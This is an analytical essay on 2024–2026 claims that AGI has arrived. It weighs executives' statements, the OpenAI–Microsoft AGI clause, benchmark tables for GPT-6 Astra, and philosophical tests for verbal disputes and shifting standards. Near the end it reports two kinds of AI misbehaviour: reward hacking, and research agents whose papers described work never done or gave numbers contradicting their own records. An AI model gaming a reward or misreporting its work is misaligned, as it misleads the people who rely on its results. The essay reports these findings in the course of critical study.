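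In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues that it is circular to judge language models by the outward signs of intelligence, because engineers build them to produce those signs. The objection is strong for fluent prose or a comforting reply, where seeming right is easy to confuse with being right. It is much weaker where a result can be checked independently. Salvaggio concedes that code either runs or doesn't, and the same goes for a computer-verified proof.

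The last objection comes from another letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*. Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, although only the human mind is one. Engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci holds that this explains the models' behavior without any need for understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence that the mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

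However, engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing what it has learned to do. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The proposed test also seems to rule out every machine, because a machine's workings fully account for its behavior, whether or not anyone understands them. Yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. People would fail the test too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, unless being human exempts them.

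## Executives' declarations that name no test

Unlike Chen and colleagues, who set out their premises and answered objections to them, business leaders have mostly declared AGI in a sentence or two, on podcasts, at press briefings or in court papers. Several said something different a few months later. The four questions (which successes a speaker cites, which failures they excuse, who they compare the system with and what would change their mind) still help, but a short remark rarely answers all of them. Several remarks by the same person can reveal more, because readers can check whether a single threshold fits them all.

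### Musk's lawsuit and the AGI clause

When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, he claimed in his complaint that GPT-4 was AGI and reasoned better than average humans. He cited its exam results, including a score around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. He also cited the Microsoft researchers who had described the model as an early, still incomplete AGI, although "incomplete" weakens his claim. Musk's implied rule resembles Kazemi's, since both compare a model with ordinary people. But Musk's evidence came largely from exams, which are a small part of what people do.

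The label mattered because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and if GPT-4 already was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it. Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and outside the license, so he had a reason to argue for a low threshold.

OpenAI had a reason to argue for a high threshold for AGI. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that GPT-4 was not AGI because people still did vastly more of the economy's work than it did. His argument resembles the company's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but Kwon's version confuses ability with adoption. A system that could outperform people at most jobs would fail his test on the day of its release because no employer would have used it yet. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court had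 ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and filed a new one in federal court that August.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the clause in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they turned out to be AGI. OpenAI would have to share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. The panel would have needed a ranking rule, but the companies did not give one in their announcement.

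By early May 2026 the companies had amended the agreement again. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's license became non-exclusive through 2032. According to an account Siegler quotes, Greg Brockman told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. An OpenAI executive could now say that AGI had arrived without affecting what the company owed Microsoft.

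### Altman's claims and retractions

Sam Altman announced in September 2023 that AGI had arrived, then took it back within hours. In December 2025 he again suggested it had arrived, proposing that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and adding "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He also said that nobody had ever defined the term, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*.

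In a Forbes profile of February 2026, Sam Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) reproduces both remarks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Forbes he did not think anyone was "anywhere close to AGI", according to *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*.

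Later that month Altman said in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that before Astra came out, he was calling AGI very close and placing the earlier model GPT-5.6 near the threshold. Around the time of Astra's launch he called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

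Taken literally, these remarks don't fit any fixed threshold, because a company that had built AGI in December could not still be approaching it in February. The December remark is easier to understand as a proposal to stop arguing about the word. Altman made it to move on to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or scientist running a very large lab than any person could, even one using AI. This is a peak rule with an extremely high standard of comparison, and it is more specific than what Altman has said about AGI.

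### Huang and the company that doesn't last

At a New York Times conference in 2023, Jensen Huang described AGI as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). He didn't list the tests, but his definition at the time was something like a test, because it compared software with an ordinary person and a bad enough result would have counted against a claim that AGI had arrived.

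In March 2026, Huang instead answered using Lex Fridman's definition of AGI, an AI that builds a billion-dollar technology company. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Fridman first describes this as an AI that could "essentially do your job" and suggests it could be five to 20 years away. Huang replies, "I think it's now."

When Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said it was possible, because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever". He imagined an agent creating an app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each before it goes out of business. Two billion users at that price would bring in the billion dollars. He thought most websites of the early internet boom were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now produce. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

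Huang's example therefore treats one brief success as enough. This is closest to a peak rule, but more lenient than usual, because a chess program passes a peak rule by playing superbly in game after game, while Huang's agent has to succeed only once. If each of 100,000 agents independently has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a hit, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%, although almost every agent fails. One agent's success could therefore be luck, like a lottery win, rather than evidence of ability.

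The success Huang described was also hypothetical. He said that people in China were sending agents out to look for work and make money, but he named no agent that had built a billion-dollar company, saying only that it was "not out of the question". A claim that AGI has been achieved needs more support than the possibility of an existing system doing something impressive.

Huang's caveats matter more than most headlines suggested. His job is to run Nvidia, so if AGI means an AI that can do his job, as Fridman first put it, then the zero odds amount to a denial that AGI exists. His claim depends on the second part of Fridman's definition, which replaces the job with a sum of money and sets no minimum time. Later in the interview, Huang distinguished a job from its tasks. He said computer vision had become superhuman around 2020 and every radiology system now uses it, yet the number of radiologists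 had grown. He explained that their purpose is to diagnose disease, not just to study scans. By that reasoning, an agent that produces one hit has done a task but not a founder's job.

On 6 September 2026, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He added that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The number of chips doesn't measure what the model can do. If AGI already existed in March, Astra could mark its arrival only if Huang was now using a higher threshold, and he didn't state one.

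### Brockman's 80% and what was missing

Brockman said much more than Huang, so his statements are easier to compare. In an interview published on 1 April 2026, he put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). He called current models superhuman at many tasks, including writing code, but said they still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do.

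According to the transcript in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman expected AGI within the next couple of years. He said it was "still going to be jagged" but would have a "floor" that covers almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. This rule requires breadth only in computer work, so it leaves out physical tasks. It allows uneven abilities as long as the weakest are good enough, but Brockman didn't say how good they had to be.

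In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman: Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck*, recorded at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia and published on 30 April, an interviewer asked Greg Brockman whether OpenAI had a formal definition of AGI. He said that it did, but that everyone has their own intuitions, and that in his view the company was "about 80% of the way there". He said the models mainly lacked context. They were remarkably capable when given all the relevant information, he said, but they had not been in the meetings or seen what was on the screen. techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) quotes him describing a similar gap, that models were smart but "not fully connected to the world".

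Brockman's 80% is not a score, because he listed no tasks that would make up the other 20%. It can't be compared with the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which is based on ten specified domains. But readers can use the gaps he named to check what he said four months later.

### What changed by September

At Astra's launch, Brockman stressed its ability to operate a computer. Until then, companies had needed a separate piece of software, called a connector, for each program a model used. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes him as saying that people had been "painstakingly building these connections". Astra could use programs as people do, by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. Before the announcement, he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that computer use had "really crossed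 the threshold for me" and was almost a universal connector.

In April, Brockman said that models lacked a connection to the world, and in September he pointed to progress on that problem. This counts in his favor, because someone who only wanted an excuse to say "AGI" would probably have chosen a more impressive result, such as one of OpenAI's in mathematics.

But his standard also seems to have loosened. In April he described the floor he expected from AGI. In September he told Stratechery that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". The threshold remark was a prediction about other people's opinions, not a claim that his floor had been reached. At the briefing, he said that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

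The most direct version of the claim, and the hardest to trace, is attributed to Brockman. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and links to the Stratechery interview, but those words are not in the interview's transcript. He expressed the same belief at the briefing that Fried covered, so the exact wording matters less.

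Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, and asked whether writing things down was enough. Brockman said that where a system stores its memories was a detail. He cared whether it could learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, and he thought notes had worked surprisingly well. Hendrycks and colleagues would have given such notes no credit, because they count them as a workaround. By Brockman's standard, a system with notes could pass if it behaved as though it remembered, but to answer Patel's complaint, he would still need to show that it gets better at a job over time.

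A third change was to the companies' agreement rather than to the system or the rule. Under the 2025 terms, an official declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, with revenue at stake. In September, using the word had no such consequences. This could explain why Brockman felt free to use it, though he had still said 80% at the end of April, when the companies were amending the agreement or had just done so.

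### Astra's scores under each rule

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but doesn't call it AGI. It also lists many results, some of which appear below as percentages, except for the index in the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7 | not given | 72.6 |
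| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 31.4 | 41.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | not given | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 65.7 | 61.2 |

The first three rows form a jagged profile, and the next table applies the ranking rules to them. The levels are illustrative, since neither Brockman nor Huang gave any. With only three scores, a breadth rule that allowed one exception would be the same as the majority rule, so here the breadth rule requires a modest level in all three.

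| Rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Peak: at least 95 in one test | fails | passes |
| Majority: at least 50 in two tests | passes | passes |
| Breadth: at least 40 in all three | fails | passes |
| Weakest domain: lowest score at least 50 | fails | fails |
| Average: at least 70 | fails (55.6) | passes (70.5) |

Three of these rules make Astra the first of the two models to qualify, but only because of the chosen levels. Under a peak rule, only Astra qualifies at any level above 83 and up to 97.6. The same is true above 18.1 and up to 41.4 for a rule based on the lowest score, and above 55.6 and up to 70.5 for the average rule. Someone who picks the level after seeing the results can therefore make almost any new model that beats the last one mark the arrival of AGI. Brockman and Huang could have avoided this by naming a level before the launch.

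The result is different for an average rule that uses the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests into one number. Astra leads Sol, OpenAI's previous model, by only 0.3 points on the index, so a threshold that separated them would have to fall within that gap. Claude Fable 5.1, a competitor's model, would also pass that threshold, by 4.5 points. Anyone who thinks Astra is AGI because of its overall level therefore has to say the same of Claude Fable 5.1, and very nearly of Sol.

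The percentages also mean different things. Most adults would score near zero on FrontierMath's hardest problems, so Astra's 97.6% there is far above any ordinary person's score. The launch post gives no human result for AutomationBench, so Astra's 41.4% there could be above or below an office worker's score. Without a human result, these figures can't show whether Astra beats most people at most tasks, or whether it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as the charter requires.

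Astra's OSWorld score of 72.6% comes from a part of the test that works without internet access. It gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra completes. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for Sol. Brockman said at the briefing that Astra often works at "superhuman speed", but these times compare it with another model, not a person.

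If AutomationBench is a fair sample of what people do at a computer, a model that scores 41.4% on it doesn't yet meet the floor Brockman described in April, which is doing almost all of that work. Brockman could reply that the test is unusually hard or that it leaves out the context a real employee would have. Either reply might be right, but he would then need to name a better test.

### The AGI Society and two Australian researchers

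A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research body associated with the annual AGI conference, published its review of the two executives' claims. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". This is accurate for the September statements, but Brockman's remarks in April roughly describe a standard.

The review then tried to supply what was missing by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These include the Turing test, the coffee test, the Robot Student Test, the Nilsson Employment Test, and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage. The review concluded that there is no generally accepted test and that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For the Turing test, for example, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

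AGI Society's most useful warning is that an achievement of one system is not automatically an achievement of another, even when the same company built both. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. Independent experts still had to examine it when the review appeared. Adding up the best results of several models would repeat the mistake of counting a calculator and a chess engine as one general system because they share a menu.

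Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but would not say whether Astra qualified. These positions are consistent if he thought a stronger internal model was AGI. He didn't say so, and outsiders could not have tested that claim without access to the model.

Two Australian researchers responded to the launch in Information Age. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He added that he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Walsh is using a weakest-domain rule, with a child as the comparison for the easy tasks. Unlike Brockman and Huang, he names a kind of result that would prove him wrong. But he gives no example of such a task, so his remark is a prediction and not yet evidence against Astra.

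Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies how to evaluate AI, criticized OpenAI's definitions. She said that what counts as "economically valuable" work depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and that OpenAI's charter favors productivity over care, ethical judgment and social knowledge. If a country starts paying for care that relatives used to provide for free, for example, more work counts as economically valuable, and a system that outperformed humans at most such work could stop meeting the definition without having changed.

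OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what tasks and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she sees no definition stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason not to accept the claim, but an equally good reason not to deny it confidently. Walsh can deny that Astra is AGI because he has a standard in mind, even if others would reject that standard.

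### What a financial interest does to a claim

Most of the people in this dispute benefit if others believe them. TechSpot notes that Huang had argued on an August earnings call that customers needed more computing power, which Nvidia sells, to profit more from AI. Fortune reported in February 2026 on Nvidia's pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a pledge Huang said was "never a commitment". Siegler said OpenAI had "absolutely nothing" to lose by using the term AGI for marketing.

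An interest like this makes a statement less informative. Suppose a listener thinks a system is equally likely to be AGI or not, and that its seller would declare it AGI with a probability of 90% if it were and 80% if it weren't. The declaration should raise the listener's estimate only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the speaker would instead lose money by making the declaration, and would make it with a probability of 30% if it were true and 3% if it were false, it should raise the estimate from 50% to about 91%.

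So a seller's declaration is still weak evidence for the claim, and the listener in the first case ends up slightly more confident than before. The calculation also applies only to the declaration. Any motive Huang may have to praise Astra doesn't change its FrontierMath score, which others can check by giving the model similar problems.

By the same reasoning, statements that don't help the executives or companies making them deserve more attention, and are better evidence about the systems than "Welcome to the AGI era". Huang gained nothing by putting the odds of agents building Nvidia at zero. Brockman's admission in April that models failed at basic tasks did not help OpenAI sell them. OpenAI also published a table in which a competitor's model led on two well-known measures.

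Denying that AGI has arrived can serve a company's interests as much as claiming it has. When Nadella told Forbes that AGI was nowhere near, the October 2025 agreement was still in force, and a panel's confirmation of AGI would have ended the revenue sharing that benefited Microsoft. In 2024, OpenAI had a legal reason to deny that GPT-4 was AGI. These interests do not show that either denial was wrong, and most of the ranking rules support the denial about GPT-4.

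Critics have less money at stake in the label, but often have a reputation to protect. Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that systems of this kind have structural flaws. He said at the Royal Society in October 2025 that a 2022 paper on the limits of making models larger had "basically got me excommunicated from the AI field". He also read out praise from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had come to share his doubts about language models. Buntz describes Marcus as relishing the change. A language model that became AGI would damage a position Marcus has defended for most of his career.

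This is a reason to check what he says, as it is with Huang. Marcus told the same audience that models mislabel the parts of an elephant and draw five hands when someone asks for three. Those examples come from models now more than a year old, and anyone with access to Astra can test in a few minutes whether it makes the same mistakes.

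## Whether the disagreement is about words, shifting standards or facts

Anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra can check whether it still draws five hands when asked for three, but two people could accept the result and disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Some observers conclude that the dispute is only about a word. Others think that one side keeps changing its standard to get the verdict it wants, or that the two sides disagree about what these systems can do. Which explanation is right depends on which speakers we compare.

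### Barring the word "AGI"

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only about how to describe them. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves along the trunk, so that the trunk is always between them. Any disagreement about whether the man goes round the squirrel disappears once people separate two meanings of "go round". He goes round it in the sense of being north, east, south and then west of it, but not in the sense of being in front of it, beside it and then behind it.

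People often can't define the words they argue about, so Chalmers proposes a test that works without definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is about more than words. If there isn't, it is verbal, except in rare cases where the language has no other way to express the disagreement.

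Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if settling whether it is true would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question.

Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI in April 2025, and Gary Marcus attacked the claim. If we test their disagreement by barring "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level", both accept that o3 gets some easy questions wrong, but they still disagree about its answers to hard ones. Cowen thought o3 beat experts on a vast array of topics. Marcus wrote that Cowen's claims "didn't survive even the day", and complained that Cowen had earlier praised an AI tool's research papers without mentioning that language models invent citations. So they would probably disagree about whether o3's answers to hard questions are still better than an expert's after someone has checked them.

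The dispute between Cowen and Marcus is partly about facts and partly about what "AGI" means. If both agreed that the sentence was false, Cowen would presumably withdraw his claim, but if both agreed that it was true, Marcus would still refuse to call o3 AGI, because he thinks AGI has to be able to do roughly anything cognitive that a human can.

Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions. AGI₁ could mean a system that beats experts on a wide range of topics, and AGI₂ one that can do any cognitive task a human can. Cowen and Marcus disagree about whether o3 is AGI₁. They probably agree that it isn't AGI₂, since Cowen admits that simple questions can trick it.

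Chalmers holds that a question is verbal only between particular people, not in itself. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 disagreement with the Google DeepMind team was almost purely verbal. Both sides thought that the chatbots of the time could attempt a very wide range of tasks but were often unreliable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called these chatbots AGI, while the team called them "Emerging AGI" and reserved the usual sense of "AGI" for better systems.

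A dispute about a word can still matter if a law or a contract depends on the word's meaning. Chalmers's example is the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is only getting contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument.

In April 2026, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying the remaining payments under their contract to technological milestones. Before then, what each company owed the other could depend on the definition of "AGI", even if everyone agreed on every test score.

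### One strong claim under five kinds of definition

In the same paper, the author sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as the achievement. An example of each kind gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria, which concern how well it could settle a public claim:

- **Test:** would competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- **Breadth:** does the definition require a range of abilities that nobody can adjust after seeing the results?
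- **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
- **Comparison:** does it say precisely whom or what the system has to match?
- **Stability:** does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. The author doesn't add up the marks, because a total would hide the differences between definitions.

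The last column of the table shows the results for the strong claim that generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks.

| What counts as the achievement | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | The strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | can pass, depending on the tasks |
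| Doing economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Reaching a level on a scale of abilities (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | fails |
| Matching a person's whole profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | fails |
| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | fails |

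A sixth position refuses to set any threshold, on the grounds that what counts as intelligence depends on people's values.

The strong claim is less demanding than it sounds, because it compares a system with a well-educated adult but only requires it to beat that adult at many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but require a system to match the adult's whole profile of abilities, so GPT-5 fails their definition. The paper concludes that nobody can publicly settle whether the claim is true or false until someone specifies the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the rule for certifying success.

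The analysis is careful, but one person chose the definitions, wrote the strong claim and gave all the marks. The author says independent people still need to repeat the exercise. The strong claim is also a reconstruction, not a quotation from any particular speaker. Vahid Kazemi came close to it when he said that o1 was better than most humans at most tasks, but he did not compare it with a well-educated adult, so the charge of borrowing a demanding comparison doesn't apply to him.

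The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. The last "fails" in the table rests on low scores in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup that kept its reasoning, which removes much of the basis for that verdict. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI.

According to the paper, better systems alone may not end the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. That is true of systems with uneven abilities, but a system that met all five kinds of definition would end most of the dispute without anyone having to choose one definition.

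### The charge of moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing its standard. Claimants say that critics demand more each time AI succeeds. AI Magazine (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that if you could go back in time and show people today's ChatGPT, most would say "that's AGI for sure". Critics say that claimants lower the standard, as Marcus said of Cowen.

People move the goalposts when they change the ranking rule, the required level or the comparison standard in their own favor after learning a result. Proving this requires an earlier standard from the *same* person. Marcus's accusation against Cowen lacks this evidence, because he cites other people's definitions and none that Cowen previously held. Cowen may have ignored the literature, but that is a different fault. It also isn't moving the goalposts if a system passes one critic's test and a different critic then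 points to another test.

Here are dated statements by two claimants and two critics.

| Speaker | Earlier standard | Later standard | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | 2023: models do nearly any information task "competently" | 2025: LaMDA was already "a real AI" in 2021 | the level fell |
| Brockman | April 2026: a floor covering almost any intellectual task at a computer | September 2026: "most people's AGI threshold" | other people's opinions replaced his own floor |
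| Marcus | 2022: three of five tasks | end of 2024: eight of ten tasks | the quota rose, with some harder tasks |
| Chollet | 2019: intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills | December 2024: AGI is here when no task is easy for people but hard for AI | a measure gained a threshold |

The charge of shifting standards fits Greg Brockman best. The earlier standard was his own, the later one is looser, and the change came when he knew what Astra could do. The change may also have affected the verdict, since Astra's score on professional tasks suggests that it hadn't reached his minimum. In his defense, he never said he had given up that minimum.

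Agüera y Arcas also lowered the level, if "a real AI" means the same as AGI. The change only extends the label to an older system, since current models would easily pass his 2023 standard.

Marcus raised his quota before any system had met the old one, and he agreed on the new list with an opponent, so he was setting a new test in advance rather than moving the goalposts. A single system that could follow a film, understand a novel and turn proofs into checkable form would meet the terms he offered Elon Musk in 2022. If Marcus then refused to count that system because it had not done eight of the ten newer tasks, he would be moving the goalposts.

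François Chollet first set a threshold for AGI in December 2024, in the same post in which he declined to call o3 AGI. The timing looks suspicious, but he had no earlier threshold to move, because his 2019 definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree and has no pass mark. People can now hold him to the 2024 criterion.

### Replacing a bad test

A test is a way to find out whether a system meets a standard, so a critic can replace a flawed test and keep the standard. GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test, for example, depended heavily on the character it played, and the test would have had this flaw even if the model had lost. A critic who rejects the test for this reason isn't moving the goalposts, as long as they still apply the same standard.

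Developers also object to tests. OpenAI's complaint about the official ARC-AGI-3 setup was reasonable, though it served the company's interests. A useful check on any such objection is whether it would be equally sound if the result had gone the other way.

The definitional paper praises the change from the first ARC-AGI test to the second as public, justified and applied only to later results. But the new puzzles were much harder, so scores on the two versions can't be compared directly. The paper therefore gives Chollet's definition only a partial mark for stability.

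The meaning of AGI has also drifted across the field, without any one person changing it. *agi (disambiguation)* quotes an early definition by Ben Goertzel, which requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Melanie Mitchell's 2024 survey of the meanings of AGI includes Demis Hassabis's definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which doesn't mention self-understanding or self-control.

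Goertzel's wording is evidence against Altman's confident guess about people in the past. They might have been amazed by ChatGPT but still noticed that it lacked some of what they had asked for. Some people who say AGI has arrived accept this point. *AGI is Here* applies the label to models newer than GPT-5, but acknowledges that people often use "AGI" for a system that also keeps learning, perceives the world fully and can control a robot. The essay calls the current models "minimum viable AGI" instead.

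### Do the weaknesses share one cause?

Even if everyone adopted the same definition of AGI, they would still disagree about some facts, such as whether the systems' failures are separate problems or symptoms of a single one.

Marcus thinks language models' failures are symptoms of a general weakness. In September 2023 he called the models "pointillistic", meaning that they do well when a prompt is close to many examples in their training data but often fail when it differs subtly from those examples. He repeated the diagnosis when o3 came out. kruer (2026) gives a similar explanation in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, arguing that companies can teach a model almost any specific task that has a clear measure of success, but that small changes to the task lead to failure or to "reward hacking", where the model finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted.

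This would explain why critics aren't impressed when a famous mistake disappears. They expect another one just outside the range of the new training data. It would also explain how the same kind of system can succeed at advanced mathematics and need supervision on simple work. As kruer points out, a theorem is already an exact statement of what the model has to achieve, and the program that checks the proof is very hard to fool. Most jobs have neither an exact goal nor a check that is so hard to fool.

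This explanation fits some failures well, such as o3's answer to Ethan Mollick's altered surgeon riddle. But the carrying errors in long sums and Astra's lower scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup each seem to have a separate cause. The failure to learn on the job has yet another cause, which is that models stay fixed after release.

The single-cause theory is also too easy to defend after the fact. Companies rarely publish their training data, so a critic can explain any failure by saying the question was too far from the data, and any success by saying it was close enough. A fair test would be to predict, before anyone tries them, which variations of a task a new model will fail.

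If several low scores in a capability profile have one cause, a rule that counts domains records one defect as several failures, and a single advance could fix them all. If the causes are separate, developers will probably have to fix them one at a time.

### Do weaknesses shrink as fast as strengths grow?

The scores are mixed evidence on this question. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the average score over ten domains more than doubled, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a major weakness shrank from one model to the next, with Astra scoring about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup.

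The answer can also depend on how people measure the gap. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% in its strong domain and from 10% to 30% in its weak one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong domain | 80% | 90% |
| Weak domain | 10% | 30% |
| Difference in points | 70 | 60 |
| Errors in the weak domain for each error in the strong one | 4.5 | 7 |

The gap shrinks when measured as the difference between scores but grows when measured as the ratio of error rates, so an optimist and a pessimist could both cite this model correctly. Error rates matter more to someone deciding where to leave a system unsupervised, while the gain in points shows how many more tasks it can now do.

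### Do test scores carry over to open-ended work?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that success at tasks with checkable answers shows how well a system will do when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like.

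Their main evidence is an experiment by a team that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They knew the subject thoroughly, and the agent couldn't look up their findings because these weren't online yet.

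The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, then ruled them out based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets. In dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying something else.

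The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain the result. Both models are older than Astra.

Other studies point the same way:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions. That is a strict standard, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.
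- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.
- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

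These results are good evidence that a gap exists, but weaker evidence that it is growing. The experiment with the two papers covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. METR also reported that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides some evidence of a growing gap between benchmark estimates of AI's abilities and its performance in real work. Naam compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person, according to benchmarks and according to figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. However, Naam estimated the benchmark figures by converting scores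 from another index, and the conversion could account for some of the difference.

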